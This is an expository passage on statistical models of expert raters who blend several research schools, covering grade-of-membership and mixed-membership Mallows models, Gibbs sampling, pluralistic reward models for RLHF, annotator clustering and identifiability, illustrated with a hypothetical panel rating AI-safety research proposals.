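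The pure types were less convincing. The percentage of a player's baskets that came from a teammate's pass has to lie between 0 and 100, but the estimated average was outside this range for four of the five pure types, and for one it was −179%. The model still fitted the statistics of real players well, because no player came close to belonging wholly to the types with the most extreme values. *Flexible Regularized Estimation in High-Dimensional Mixed Membership Models* (2022) makes the related criticism that the version of Heller and colleagues' model for continuous data is rigid and its parameters can be awkward to interpret. On a panel, the equivalent would be a school whose pure members give proposals a 7 on a scale that stops at 5. The shares might describe the actual raters quite well, even though no pure member could exist.

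An expert's overall rating often combines several judgments. Noor might judge a proposal's importance as school A would and its tractability as school B would, then give it a 3 overall. She has switched between schools within a single rating, yet her score places her between them. If the panel collected separate scores, the switch would show up as a 5 for importance and a 1 for tractability. Whether a rater appears to switch between schools or stand between them can therefore depend on how finely the panel records her judgments.

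### Averaging choices or averaging rewards

A pairwise choice has only two outcomes, so either average can describe a blended rater. Suppose proposal *i* scores three points higher than proposal *j* under school A (a reward gap of +3) and one point lower under school B (a gap of −1). Under the Bradley–Terry model, pure members of A choose *i* 95% of the time, and pure members of B choose it 27% of the time.

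If we average the choice probabilities, an even blend chooses *i* with probability (0.95 + 0.27)/2 = 0.61. If we average the rewards instead, the reward gap is (3 − 1)/2 = +1, and the probability is 0.73. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the log-odds of the choice, so averaging rewards is the same as taking the geometric average used in partial membership models.

| Share in school A | Averaging choice probabilities | Blended reward gap | Averaging rewards |
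|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | +0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | +1.0 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | +1.8 | 0.86 |

A rater with 30% of her membership in school A and 70% in school B would choose B's favourite slightly more often if we average choice probabilities, but A's favourite more often if we average rewards. The choice of average can therefore change which proposal the model predicts a rater will prefer, as well as how strongly.

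School A has this influence because its rewards are on a larger scale. If its gap doubled to +6, averaging rewards would raise the even blend's probability from 0.73 to 0.92. Averaging choice probabilities would raise it only from 0.61 to 0.63, and a larger gap would add almost nothing. Pure members of A cannot choose *i* more than 100% of the time, so A can add at most the rater's share in A to the blended probability. Reward gaps have no such limit, so when rewards are averaged, a school with a large enough scale can determine nearly every choice of a rater who belongs mostly to the other school.

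In the Bradley–Terry model, a large reward gap means that a school's pure members make the same choice more consistently, not that the school cares more about the question. Members of school A might all apply the same checklist, while members of school B share a goal but often disagree about which proposal serves it. Averaging rewards would then favour school A. The scale of the rewards can also depend on how a developer trained each school's reward model, such as how strongly the training discouraged extreme scores.

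One remedy is to divide each school's rewards by their standard deviation over the same set of proposals, which puts both schools on a common scale. If A's rewards vary three times as much as B's, A's gap of +3 shrinks to +1 in B's units, and an even blend chooses each proposal half the time. But some of the difference in scale may exist because pure members of A have firmer views on these proposals, and the adjustment hides that. The adjustment also depends on which proposals are in the set. A developer who averages rewards has to decide how much a school's consistency should count.

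Three proposals are enough to show which average describes a rater better. Suppose proposal *i* is three points ahead of *j* in school A and one point behind it in school B, and the gaps between *j* and a third proposal, *k*, are the same. The gap between *i* and *k* is then +6 in school A and −2 in school B.

A rater who averages rewards chooses *i* over *j* 73% of the time, *j* over *k* 73% of the time and *i* over *k* 88% of the time. For a rater who switches, the figures are 61%, 61% and 56%. The last figure is lower because the wider gap between *i* and *k* makes members of B much more likely to choose *k*, while members of A already rejected *k* nearly every time. No single set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the switching rater's choices, since the two 61% figures would imply choosing *i* over *k* 71% of the time. A developer can fit reward models by averaging either rewards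 or choice probabilities, but an ordinary model with one score per proposal can only approximate a rater who switches.

### A school for each topic

Both averages give a rater the same shares for every proposal, but Noor's career suggests that hers vary by topic. She may judge interpretability proposals by the standards of her old interpretability group, and control proposals by those of her control team. If so, she approves the deception proposal with probability 0.9, like a pure member of the understanding-first school, and the monitoring proposal with probability 0.8, like a pure member of the safeguards-first school.

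Each of Noor's probabilities is within the range of the two schools, but no single set of shares can produce both. For the deception and monitoring proposals, the understanding-first school's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, and the safeguards-first school's are 0.3 and 0.8. Both pairs add up to 1.1, so every arithmetic blend of them does too, whereas Noor's add up to 1.7. In Erosheva's geometric picture, Noor lies well off the line between the two schools. A geometric average can't produce her pair either, because it gives 0.9 for the deception proposal only if she belongs wholly to the understanding-first school, and then it gives 0.2 for the monitoring proposal.

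If she rated many proposals of both kinds, a GoM model with these profiles would put her share at about one half. It would predict that she approves roughly 60% of the interpretability proposals and 50% of the control proposals, which is too low for both. Someone reading her shares might conclude that she is lukewarm about everything, when she is enthusiastic about both.

Switching by topic also differs from switching in the GoM model, where a rater follows a randomly chosen school on each question. If Noor forgot her first answer and rated the same proposal again, she could follow the other school under the GoM model, but she would follow the same one if her school depended on the topic.

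The US Senate may be an example. Heller and colleagues applied a partial membership model to the votes of 99 senators on 633 questions in 2001 and 2002. Two clusters matched the parties, and around 20% of senators fell reasonably far between them. An ordinary mixture model, with the number of classes inferred from the data, put nine moderates in a separate class and predicted senators' votes slightly less well on average than the partial membership model.

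Neither analysis shows why a senator is in the middle. The Engaging Market Research blog post about this work, *Clusters May Be Categorical but Cluster Membership Is Not All-or-None*, points out that senators from states with large military bases often vote alike on military spending, regardless of party. Such a senator might follow her party on most bills and her state on a few. A single share in each party would make her look like a moderate.

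*Multivariate mixed membership modeling* (Russo, Singer and Dunson, 2019) allows for this by giving each person a separate membership vector for each topic. Noor could have a share of 1 in the understanding-first school on interpretability and a share of 1 in the safeguards-first school on control. The vectors can correlate across topics, so a rater's answers on one topic can still help estimate her shares on another. Russo and colleagues developed the model to study malaria risk on the Brazilian Amazon frontier, where a household's behaviour and its physical surroundings may carry different levels of risk.

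They prove that, for a fixed number of profiles, the best fit with separate vectors is never worse than the best fit with one, because a person's separate vectors can be identical. But using separate vectors means estimating more shares from the same answers. In the earlier example with ten answers, the standard error of a share was about 0.19, so a rater who judges twenty proposals on two topics would still have quite uncertain shares in each.

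*Dimension-Grouped Mixed Membership Models for Multivariate Categorical Data* (Gu, Erosheva and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that gives each person one membership vector, sorts the questions into groups, and draws a school once for each group rather than once for each question. The model is the same as the latent class model when all questions are in one group, and the same as the GoM model when every question has its own group.

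Suppose Noor has equal shares in the two schools and judges ten proposals on interpretability and ten on control. Under GoM, the chance that she follows the understanding-first school on all ten interpretability proposals and the safeguards-first school on all ten control proposals is about one in a million. If each topic forms a group, the chance is one in four. The method can also infer the groups from the data, which helps if nobody knows in advance where raters change their standards. But it still treats which school Noor follows on each topic as random, although her career largely explains it, so separate vectors describe her better.

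### A view outside every blend

A researcher who learns from two schools may reach a conclusion that neither of them holds. Suppose Noor learned from interpretability that large models contain structures that small ones lack, and from control that a model must be fairly capable before it can seriously test a safeguard. She therefore doubts that experiments on small models show much about the systems that matter. Pure members of either school approve 70% of such experiments, but Noor approves only 10%.

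Her approval rate is outside the schools' range, so no set of shares can produce it, whether the average is arithmetic or geometric. Blending rewards has the same limitation. If both schools prefer one proposal to another, with reward gaps of +2 and +1, every blend of them has a gap between +1 and +2. A blended rater can settle a disagreement between her schools in many ways, but she can never reject what they agree on, even with separate shares for each topic.

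The model would still give Noor shares that could look reasonable. Her estimated shares depend only on the proposals where the schools differ, so her answers about small-model experiments, on which the schools agree, have no effect. If she divides her approvals evenly on the proposals where the schools differ, the model will put her at about one half in each school, and more such answers will make that estimate more precise. Her most distinctive opinion appears only as a poor fit between her answers and the model's predictions. Suppose the model gives her a 0.7 probability of approving each small-model experiment, and she approves one of ten. The chance of so few approvals under the model would be about 1 in 7,000. A researcher who reports only the shares would miss this, so each rater's answers are worth checking against the model's predictions, especially where the schools agree.

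Adding a third school would make sense if several raters shared Noor's doubts. If she is the only one, a profile fitted to her answers would describe one person rather than a school. More profiles also make the shares harder to understand. Russo and colleagues argue that once many people have shares in four or more profiles, it is hard to write a coherent sentence about what their membership means, and they prefer two or three.

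Another option is to keep the two schools and give each rater a personal adjustment on top of her blend. In a reward model, this would be an extra term for how far her score for a proposal differs from the weighted average of the schools' scores. Estimating that term requires enough ratings from her to distinguish a settled opinion from an occasional odd answer. A model that represents Noor only by her shares would predict that she approves of small-model experiments, despite her objection to them.

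## Fitting the models to scores and pairwise choices

In the examples so far, the schools' profiles were known. A developer with a real panel has only the raters' answers, and has to estimate from them both what a pure member of each school would say and each rater's mix of schools. Either is fairly easy to estimate once the other is known, and many fitting methods alternate between estimating the two. For pairwise choices, developers can also use existing methods for finding topics in documents.

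### Raters as documents

A topic model starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each document. Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015), in *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from pairwise comparisons*, build the same kind of table from choices. Each rater is a document, each choice is a word, and each school is a topic. Choosing the deception proposal over the monitoring proposal is one word, and the opposite choice is another. Ten proposals give 90 possible words, and the 135 proposals in TASTE would give 18,090.

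The Mixed Membership Mallows Model uses the statistician Mallows's 1957 model of noisy rankings. Each school has a reference ranking (its typical order of preference) and a dispersion φ between 0 and 1, which sets how far its members stray from that order. The probability of any ranking is proportional to φᵈ, where *d* is the number of pairs that it orders differently from the reference ranking. Members always give the reference ranking when φ = 0, and every ranking is equally likely when φ = 1.

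With three proposals and φ = 0.5, the reference ranking has weight 1. Two rankings reverse one pair, with weight 0.5 each, two reverse two pairs, with weight 0.25 each, and the complete reversal has weight 0.125. The weights sum to 2.625, so a member gives the reference ranking 38% of the time. She puts the school's first proposal above its second 67% of the time and above its third 76% of the time, because noise is less likely to reverse proposals that are further apart in the reference ranking.

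The model generates a panel's choices in five steps:

1. Draw the rater's shares. Noor might get 0.6 in the understanding-first school and 0.4 in the safeguards-first school.
2. Draw a pair of proposals for her to compare.
3. Draw a school for this comparison, with her shares as the probabilities.
4. Draw a noisy ranking of all the proposals from that school's Mallows model.
5. Read off which of the two proposals is higher in the ranking, and record that as her choice.

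The model repeats the last four steps from scratch for each comparison, so Noor can be inconsistent either because she switched schools or because she followed the same school but drew a different ranking. An earlier model by Ding and colleagues gave each school one fixed ranking, so only switching schools could explain her inconsistency.

Let βₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that a ranking drawn from school *k* puts proposal *i* above proposal *j*. For a given pair, a rater with shares *g* then makes that choice with probability

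P(*i* over *j*, given *g*) = Σₖ *g*ₖ βₖ(*i*, *j*).

This is the GoM formula applied to choices, so it averages choice probabilities rather than rewards. Multiplying βₖ(*i*, *j*) by the chance that the pair comes up gives the probability of the corresponding word in topic *k*. Ding and colleagues prove that the model is statistically equivalent to a topic model, so any topic-modelling algorithm can fit it.

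The fitted topics are easy to turn back into rankings. Suppose school A's topic gives probability 0.022 to "*i* over *j*" and 0.011 to "*j* over *i*". Dividing the first by their sum gives 0.67, which is above 0.5, so school A ranks *i* above *j*. Repeating this for every pair yields the school's reference ranking. The dispersion φ can be calculated from adjacent items in that ranking, because a member of the school puts them in the reference order with probability 1/(1 + φ).

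If each rater belongs entirely to one school, the model becomes an ordinary mixture of Mallows models, a form of latent class model. A recent example, *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026), describes two clusters of users in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The models assigned a mean probability of 0.68 to the correct order of held-out pairs.

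The Mixed Membership Mallows Model assumes that the pairs a rater judges don't depend on her school, which is doubtful for a panel of experts. If raters can skip unfamiliar areas, as in TASTE, and safeguards-first raters mostly judge control proposals, a topic-modelling algorithm could pick up what each school's raters read as well as what they prefer. Noor's estimated share in the safeguards-first school might then rise only because she had judged many control proposals.

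### Choices that only one school makes

Ding and colleagues fit their model by looking for pairs that one school orders differently from all the others. If only the understanding-first school ranks the deception proposal above the monitoring proposal, a rater who makes that choice was almost certainly following that school at the time.

For each choice, the method records which other choices the same raters tend to make. When only one school makes a choice, this record reflects that school alone. The record for any other choice is a weighted average of the schools' records. If we plot the records as points, the one-school choices are the corners of a shape, and all the other points lie inside it or on its edges. The method finds the corners and expresses each remaining point as a weighted average of them to work out how each school tends to choose on every pair. The panel doesn't have to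 include raters who hold only one school's views, because the corners represent choices that only one school makes.

Under a Mallows model, every school occasionally makes every choice, and this noise makes the corners less distinct. The noise matters less when the other schools rank the two proposals far apart. At φ = 0.1, a school's members reverse neighbouring proposals about 9% of the time, but proposals two places apart less than 2% of the time.

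Ding and colleagues prove that when there are many more items than schools, almost every set of randomly drawn rankings contains a clear enough pair for each school. In their simulations with 100 items and ten schools, they counted a pair as clear for a school if every other school was at most a twentieth as likely to make the same choice. Every school had a clear pair in 87% of the sets at φ = 0.1, but in only 43% at φ = 0.5.

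Research schools do not draw their rankings at random, though. A moderate school might agree with at least one of two more extreme schools on every pair. It would then make no choice that both of the others reject, so it would have no corner of its own, and the method would describe its members as blends of the other two.

### Tests on film ratings

Ding and colleagues first tested whether the method could recover rankings they already knew. They took ten reference rankings of 100 films from MovieLens and simulated users who each made 300 comparisons. As the number of users grew, the error in the estimated rankings fell to zero for dispersions up to 0.2, but a small error remained at 0.5.

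For the second test they used real ratings of the 200 most-rated films. They counted a user as choosing one film over another if the user had given it more stars, and they ignored ties. They fitted the model to 4,000 users and tested it on the rest. The model gave the test users' choices a higher probability than the earlier model with fixed rankings did, so allowing for noise within a school improved the predictions.

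The third test was to predict how many stars a user would give a film. The method tried each number from one to five, worked out which choices it would imply against films the user had already rated, and picked the number that made those choices most probable. With 20 schools, the root mean squared error was 0.824 stars, compared with 0.872 for the model with fixed rankings. A strong method that worked directly with the stars had an error of 0.821. Turning scores into choices therefore lost little accuracy, even though it discards how many stars separate two films. A panel that scores proposals from 1 to 5 could use the same conversion.

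The method has been proven to find the right rankings as the number of raters grows, even if each rater makes only a few comparisons. An expert panel usually has few raters and many comparisons from each. The ten raters in TASTE scored about 54 proposals each, enough for up to 1,431 comparisons per rater.

### Rankings of several proposals

Raters can also rank a whole list. The standard model for such rankings is Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry. The probability that an item comes first is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the items' scores. The same formula, applied to the remaining items, gives the probability that an item comes second, and so on down the list.

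Gormley and Murphy (2009), in *Grade of membership model for rank data*, combined Plackett–Luce with partial membership. They fitted the model to an opinion poll from the 1997 presidential campaign in Ireland, where voters rank candidates in order of preference, and used blocs of voters in place of schools. They also studied the 2002 general election in *Mixed Membership Models for Rank Data*. In this kind of model, as Wang and Erosheva (2020) describe it in *Fitting Mixed Membership Models using mixedMem*, a group is drawn separately for each place on the list. Noor could therefore choose her favourite proposal as a member of one school and her second favourite as a member of the other.

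Short rankings can make the groups impossible to identify. *MoPLEx* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with four items. Suppose half of one panel ranks four proposals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other half ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. In a second panel, half the raters give the order 1, 2, 4, 3 and half give 2, 1, 3, 4. If each rater ranks only two or three of the proposals, both panels produce the same rankings equally often. Zhang and Zhang lengthen the rankings by having the AI model generate extra responses. They report 43.7% better clustering than baselines with a single ranking model or a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. With an expert panel, it is simpler to collect several answers from each rater and record who gave them. A rater who puts proposal 1 above 2 and proposal 4 above 3 must belong to the second panel.

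### The Gibbs sampler

For yes-or-no answers, or scores treated as categories, researchers usually fit the GoM model by simulation. Calculating the probability of the answers directly would require averaging over every possible set of shares for every rater, which takes too much computation. Erosheva and colleagues use a Gibbs sampler, which replaces this calculation with a long series of random draws. They give each answer a hidden label for the school the rater was following, and the sampler then repeats three steps.

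1. Assign each answer to a school. The probability of a school is proportional to the rater's current share in it multiplied by the probability that its pure members give that answer. Suppose Noor's current shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and she approves the deception proposal, which the two schools approve with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. The products are 0.54 and 0.12, so the sampler assigns her answer to the understanding-first school with probability 0.54/0.66, or 0.82.
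2. Update each rater's shares. If the sampler has assigned six of Noor's answers to one school and four to the other, it draws new shares that are probably near those proportions. A prior that treats all shares as equally likely adds one to each count, so her share in the first school averages 7/12, or 0.58.
3. Update the profiles. For each school and question, the sampler counts the yeses and noes it has assigned to that school and draws a new approval probability. If it has assigned two answers and both are yeses, the new probability averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

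After thousands of rounds, the researcher discards the early draws and averages the rest to get the estimates. The spread of the remaining draws shows how uncertain each estimate is. In TASTE, four raters scored each proposal, so with two schools of equal size, each school's profile would be based on about two scores per proposal.

The model also needs a distribution for the shares across the whole panel, usually the Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to one. Its parameters set each school's average share and a concentration, α₀. The lower α₀ is, the more raters belong almost entirely to one school rather than blending several. For two schools with equal average shares, about 81% of raters have a share of at least 0.9 in one school when α₀ is 0.2, while about 93% have between 0.3 and 0.7 in each when α₀ is 20. Erosheva and colleagues estimate α₀ from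 the data in an additional step, and warn that fixing such values without prior knowledge can bias the conclusions.

The numbering of the schools is arbitrary, so their labels can swap during a run. If schools 1 and 2 swap halfway through, a rater with a share of 0.9 in one of them will average about 0.5 in each, and will look like a bridging researcher despite belonging almost entirely to one school. Researchers have to match up the labels before they average the shares.

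Wang and Erosheva recommend a faster alternative to simulation, called variational EM. It replaces the exact distribution of the shares with a simpler one, adjusted to match the exact one as closely as possible. They applied it to the answers of 279 Americans to 19 political statements, using the three-profile model that Gross and Manrique-Vallier had already fitted by simulation. The fit took under six seconds on a laptop and led to much the same interpretation as the simulation. But the method can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so they advise trying several starting points. They also found that it sometimes estimated the average shares well but α₀ badly. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether experts are pure or blended, because α₀ describes this.

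Simulation methods also differ in accuracy. Gu and colleagues compared two samplers for their model with grouped questions. The plain Gibbs sampler explored the possible values faster, but a version with an added accept-or-reject step came closer to the true parameters, so a sampler that seems to settle quickly can still give inaccurate estimates.

A newer approach avoids simulation. Under the GoM model, the table of raters' approval probabilities is the table of shares multiplied by the table of profiles. With two schools, each rater's row is a weighted average of the same two rows, however many questions there are. This structure lets standard matrix methods recover the shares and profiles quickly, and *Covariate-assisted Grade of Membership Models via Shared Latent Geometry* builds on it.

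### Reward models with shared parts

A GoM profile covers only the proposals that the panel has judged. A reward model has to score new ones, so it needs a profile that works on any text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual method. A language model converts the text into a long list of numbers (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and a final layer multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. Several schools can share one language model, each with its own final layer, or "head", so adding a school requires only one more set of final-layer weights. The developer then has to decide how to connect people to heads.

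*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), one of the earlier answers, assigns each person an ideal point in the space of possible responses and assumes that she prefers whichever response is closer to it. Her ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. The prototypes correspond to pure raters and the weights to a membership vector. In one version of PAL, this amounts to averaging the prototypes' rewards, so it describes people whose views lie between schools.

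PAL did best when Chen and colleagues built the disagreement into the data. In one test, they added colour filters to pairs of images so that two groups of users would prefer different colours. At the strongest setting, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single shared reward function. On Reddit TL;DR, a data set in which workers compared summaries of Reddit posts, PAL predicted 59.3% of choices with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

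Chen and colleagues suspect that the instructions given to workers had removed most of the disagreement. Many preference data sets come with strict rubrics, and in one image collection's training data, people who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time. A developer who tells experts exactly how to weigh importance against tractability may get more consistent ratings but could also hide the differences between schools.

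*LoRe* (2025), short for low-rank reward modelling, uses a small set of shared reward functions in place of ideal points. Each person again has non-negative weights that sum to one. When a new rater joins, the developer keeps the reward functions fixed and estimates only her weights. *LoRe* reports better predictions than its baselines, especially for people not in the training data. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a related method that needed as few as ten comparisons to place a new person.

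Learning the shared functions takes more people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) also describes each person by weights on shared functions. It proves a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error in the wider population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never reaches zero, even if each rater makes unlimited comparisons. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a different person.

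That advice conflicts with the aim of learning whether people blend several schools, which requires several answers from each person. Chen and colleagues also found in simulations that several prototypes could predict worse than one if each person supplied too few comparisons. A developer who wants to learn both the schools and each person's shares of them needs many raters and several comparisons from each.

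### Negative weights

*LoRe* requires a rater's weight on each school to be zero or more, while Freedman also allows negative weights. Her experiment used six moral values, such as care, equality and authority, as the shared functions, and simulated people from three different centuries. A typical sixteenth-century traditionalist had a weight of −1.0 on equality, and a typical twenty-first-century progressive had +1.2. The estimated rewards ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs the same way as the true rewards, depending on the century. Freedman generated the choices from the same kind of model that she then fitted, so the result shows that the method can recover such weights when they exist, but not that real people have them.

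A negative weight on a value is easy to understand, because some people object to equality or to authority. A negative weight on a school would mean that the school's approval counts against a proposal. Suppose one of Noor's former colleagues has a weight of 1.3 on the understanding-first school and −0.3 on the safeguards-first school. If the first school scores the deception proposal three points above the monitoring proposal, and the second scores it one point below, his gap is 1.3 × 3 + (−0.3) × (−1), or 4.2 points. He prefers the deception proposal more strongly than pure members of the understanding-first school do, partly because the safeguards-first school prefers the monitoring proposal.

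Negative weights also allow a rater to reject something that both schools favour, which no ordinary blend can do. If one school prefers a proposal by two points and the other by one, weights of −0.5 and 0.3 give the rater a gap of −0.7. These weights could represent Noor's doubts about small-model experiments, but the model would then also predict that she dislikes most of what the understanding-first school likes, when she objects to only one kind of experiment.

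Negative weights don't work for someone who switches between schools, because nobody can follow a school on −30% of questions. If we used the colleague's weights to average choice probabilities, his probability of choosing the deception proposal would be above 1. The weights make sense only for averaging rewards. Freedman's weights also don't have to sum to one. Doubling all of them leaves a person's ranking unchanged but makes her pairwise choices more consistent. Their overall size therefore measures consistency and only their proportions describe her outlook, so they are no longer membership shares.

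### Weights that depend on the prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, make the weights depend on the prompt instead of the person. They assume that each recorded choice comes from one of several hidden groups and that some groups matter more for some prompts. A small network called a router takes the prompt and outputs a weight for each group's reward head. The model then uses these weights to average the groups' choice probabilities.

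*MiCRo* reports a test on two data sets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, which have separate judgments of qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and humour. The judgments were turned into pairs and mixed together, and the heads were trained without labels showing which quality each pair was about. The router was then given 50 examples for each quality, with the desired quality described in the prompt.

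| | One reward function | Several heads, fixed weights | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |

The router used information about the desired quality that the fixed weights could not use. Its advantage therefore shows how much knowing the context helps, but not whether people hold a blend of views from several schools.

On an expert panel, a router might learn to score interpretability proposals mainly by the standards of the understanding-first school, and control proposals mainly by those of the safeguards-first school. This matches how Noor changes her standards by topic, but the router would make the same predictions for her former colleagues, some of whom apply understanding-first standards to everything. To describe both Noor and these colleagues, the weights would have to depend on the rater as well as the topic, as in Russo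 and colleagues' model.

### Sorting raters into groups

Two studies from 2026 use hard clustering. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) studied 21 of the workers who compared Reddit TL;DR summaries. They trained a model that learned 16 numbers for each worker, used these to assign each worker to one of two groups, and trained a separate reward model for each group. The two reward models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out choices, compared with 52.1% for a single model for all 21 workers.

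The improvement is at most about one percentage point, and Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary. They also give only a single figure for the shared model across all workers, so part of the gap could arise because one group's choices were easier to predict.

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group annotators directly by how often they agree. They measure each pair's agreement on the texts both labelled, turn the scores into distances, and apply k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, usually with three clusters. Each cluster then gets its own label for a text, normally by majority vote.

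Belay and colleagues' 40 data sets cover sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. Clustering the annotators made sense for 15 of these, where the annotators outnumbered the labels on each text. On those 15, they compared one model trained on majority labels, a separate model for each annotator, and a separate model for each cluster. The last two approaches combined the models' predictions by vote. The cluster models beat the majority-label model on 11 of the 15 data sets and the individual models on 11. Some gains were very large. For sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, the score rose from about 24 out of 100 with either alternative to 51 with clusters.

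Part of the gain over individual models comes from having more data per model. One of the eleven Pidgin annotators had labelled 7,982 texts and another only 676, too few to train a good model. Any sensible pooling would help, so the result is only weak evidence that the clusters correspond to real differences in outlook. Comparing the clusters with random groups of the same sizes would help separate the two explanations. Belay and colleagues also scored every approach against the majority label, so the scores measure how well the clusters together predict the consensus, not whether they preserve the views of a minority.

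Agreement-based clustering would place Noor somewhat arbitrarily. If she agreed with understanding-first raters on 71% of proposals and with safeguards-first raters on 70%, the algorithm could put her wholly in the first cluster. The majority vote in that cluster would then discard many of the judgments on which she differs from the other members.

### Blends compared with hard clusters

The methods make quite different assumptions about someone like Noor, but their tests mostly compare them with simpler models, not with each other.

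| Method | How it would treat Noor | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Draws a school for each choice, according to her shares | Schools with fixed rankings; methods based on star ratings |
| Chen and colleagues | Places her between prototypes | One shared reward function |
| Freedman | Gives her weights that can be negative | The true rewards of simulated people |
| Shen and colleagues | Ignores who she is and uses the prompt | One reward function; fixed weights |
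| Shashidhar and colleagues | Puts her in one group | One shared reward model |
| Belay and colleagues | Puts her in one group | Majority labels; one model per annotator |

Shen and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison among the reward models. Their version with fixed weights follows an earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, which they describe as learning weights by hard clustering. But their own model differs from it in using the prompt, not in letting a person belong to several groups.

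Blends and clusters can be compared indirectly on Reddit TL;DR. Chen and colleagues gained at most 0.4 percentage points from blends, and Shashidhar and colleagues gained up to 1.1 from clusters. These figures don't show that clusters work better, because the two studies used different language models and different selections of the data. Both gains are small, which fits the suspicion that these workers had little to disagree about.

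The Senate votes provide more direct evidence. The blended model of Heller and colleagues predicted them slightly better than separate classes did. But these votes came from senators rather than scientists, and none of the studies in the table used researchers judging research. Bao and colleagues and the TIGER study did, but neither estimated anyone's shares in different schools.

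## What ratings from a small panel can and cannot reveal

A fitting method will return profiles and shares from any set of ratings, even if quite different ones would explain the ratings just as well. A model is identifiable if different profiles and shares always predict different patterns of answers, so that enough data would show which are right. Models of blended raters are often not identifiable, or are identifiable only under an assumption about who is on the panel.

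### Why blends are harder to recover than clusters

Suppose pure members of school A approve certain proposals with probability 0.9 and pure members of school B approve them with probability 0.1. If each rater belongs to only one school, the raters' approval probabilities are all either 0.9 or 0.1, and these values are the schools' profiles. If the raters blend the two schools' views, their probabilities are spread between 0.9 and 0.1, and nothing identifies those two values as the profiles.

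Suppose every panel member's share in school A is between 0.25 and 0.75. Approval probabilities then range from 0.3 to 0.7, and at least three pairs of schools could explain them.

| Approval by pure members of A and B | Range of shares in A on the panel | Noor's share, if she approves 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.6 |

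For each rater and proposal, all three descriptions give the same probability of approval, so asking about more proposals of this kind would not help to choose between the descriptions.

Chen and Gu (2023) show in *A Spectral Method for Identifiable Grade of Membership Analysis with Binary Responses* that the ambiguity disappears if every school has at least one pure rater. The most extreme raters then mark the ends of the line, or the corners of a triangle if there are three schools. Their method picks the most extreme rater, then repeatedly adds the rater who is most extreme in the directions that those already picked do not account for, until it has one for each school. It describes everybody else as a weighted average of these people. Chen and Gu also prove that if a school has no pure rater and all the profile probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, the average answers cannot determine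 the shares and profiles.

The condition is still an assumption about the panel, since raters who approve 90% and 10% of the proposals might be pure members of two schools or 90/10 blends of two more extreme ones. If everyone is a blend, the method treats the most extreme blends as pure. On the panel above, it would report the milder schools in the second row and put Noor at 0.75.

Geneticists have the same problem. *A tutorial on how not to over-interpret STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE bar plots* explains that when every member of a group has mixed ancestry, these programs usually shift the ancestral profile to include the ancestry that all members share. People outside Africa have a few percent Neanderthal ancestry, but the programs don't detect it because it doesn't vary enough from person to person. Similarly, if every researcher on a panel has absorbed some of the safeguards-first school's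 assumptions, those assumptions will look like part of every school.

For medical data, it is often reasonable to assume that the sample includes a pure member of each type. The 1978 paper that introduced the GoM model described four types of patient, from "asymptomatic" to severely ill, and a large clinical sample probably includes somebody who fits each one. Ten researchers from two organisations are much less likely to include a pure member of every school.

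Using other data about the raters doesn't remove the need for pure ones. *Covariate-assisted Grade of Membership Models via Shared Latent Geometry* proves a similar result for a model that includes such data. Assuming a particular distribution of shares can make the answer unique. Dharmawan and Chin point out that, in their model, stretching or squeezing shares that follow a Beta distribution (the two-school version of the Dirichlet) gives shares that no longer follow one. But the data may contain little information about that difference, so the assumed distribution can determine which schools the model finds.

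Even with pure raters, it may be impossible to distinguish a third school from a blend of two others. In one of Chen and Gu's examples, the first school approves two proposals with probability 0.2 and two with probability 0.8, and the second school does the reverse. If a third school approves all four with probability 0.5, its pure members are indistinguishable from raters split evenly between the other two, and the model is not identifiable if anyone has a share in all three. If the third school instead approves all four with probability 0.8, no blend of the other two gives the same probabilities, and the model is identifiable.

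Blends also involve more unknowns. In a latent class model, every member of a school provides evidence about the same profile, whereas in a GoM model each new rater adds new shares to estimate. Chen and Gu can therefore guarantee accurate estimates only as both the number of raters and the number of questions grow. Gu and colleagues explain that the problem is easier for topic models, which don't need separate probabilities for every question. Their own model sorts the questions into groups, which allowed them to prove identifiability under certain conditions. The proof covers the profiles and the distribution of shares in the population, but not each person's shares.

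### Which opinions belong together

It can be unclear which opinions belong to the same school, as well as how extreme the schools are. Galyardt shows that different sets of profiles can produce the same list of latent classes, because we can swap the two schools' answers on any question without changing the list. With two schools and ten questions, 512 sets of profiles share one list. Only the sizes of the classes differ between these sets, and those sizes depend on how people's membership shares are distributed.

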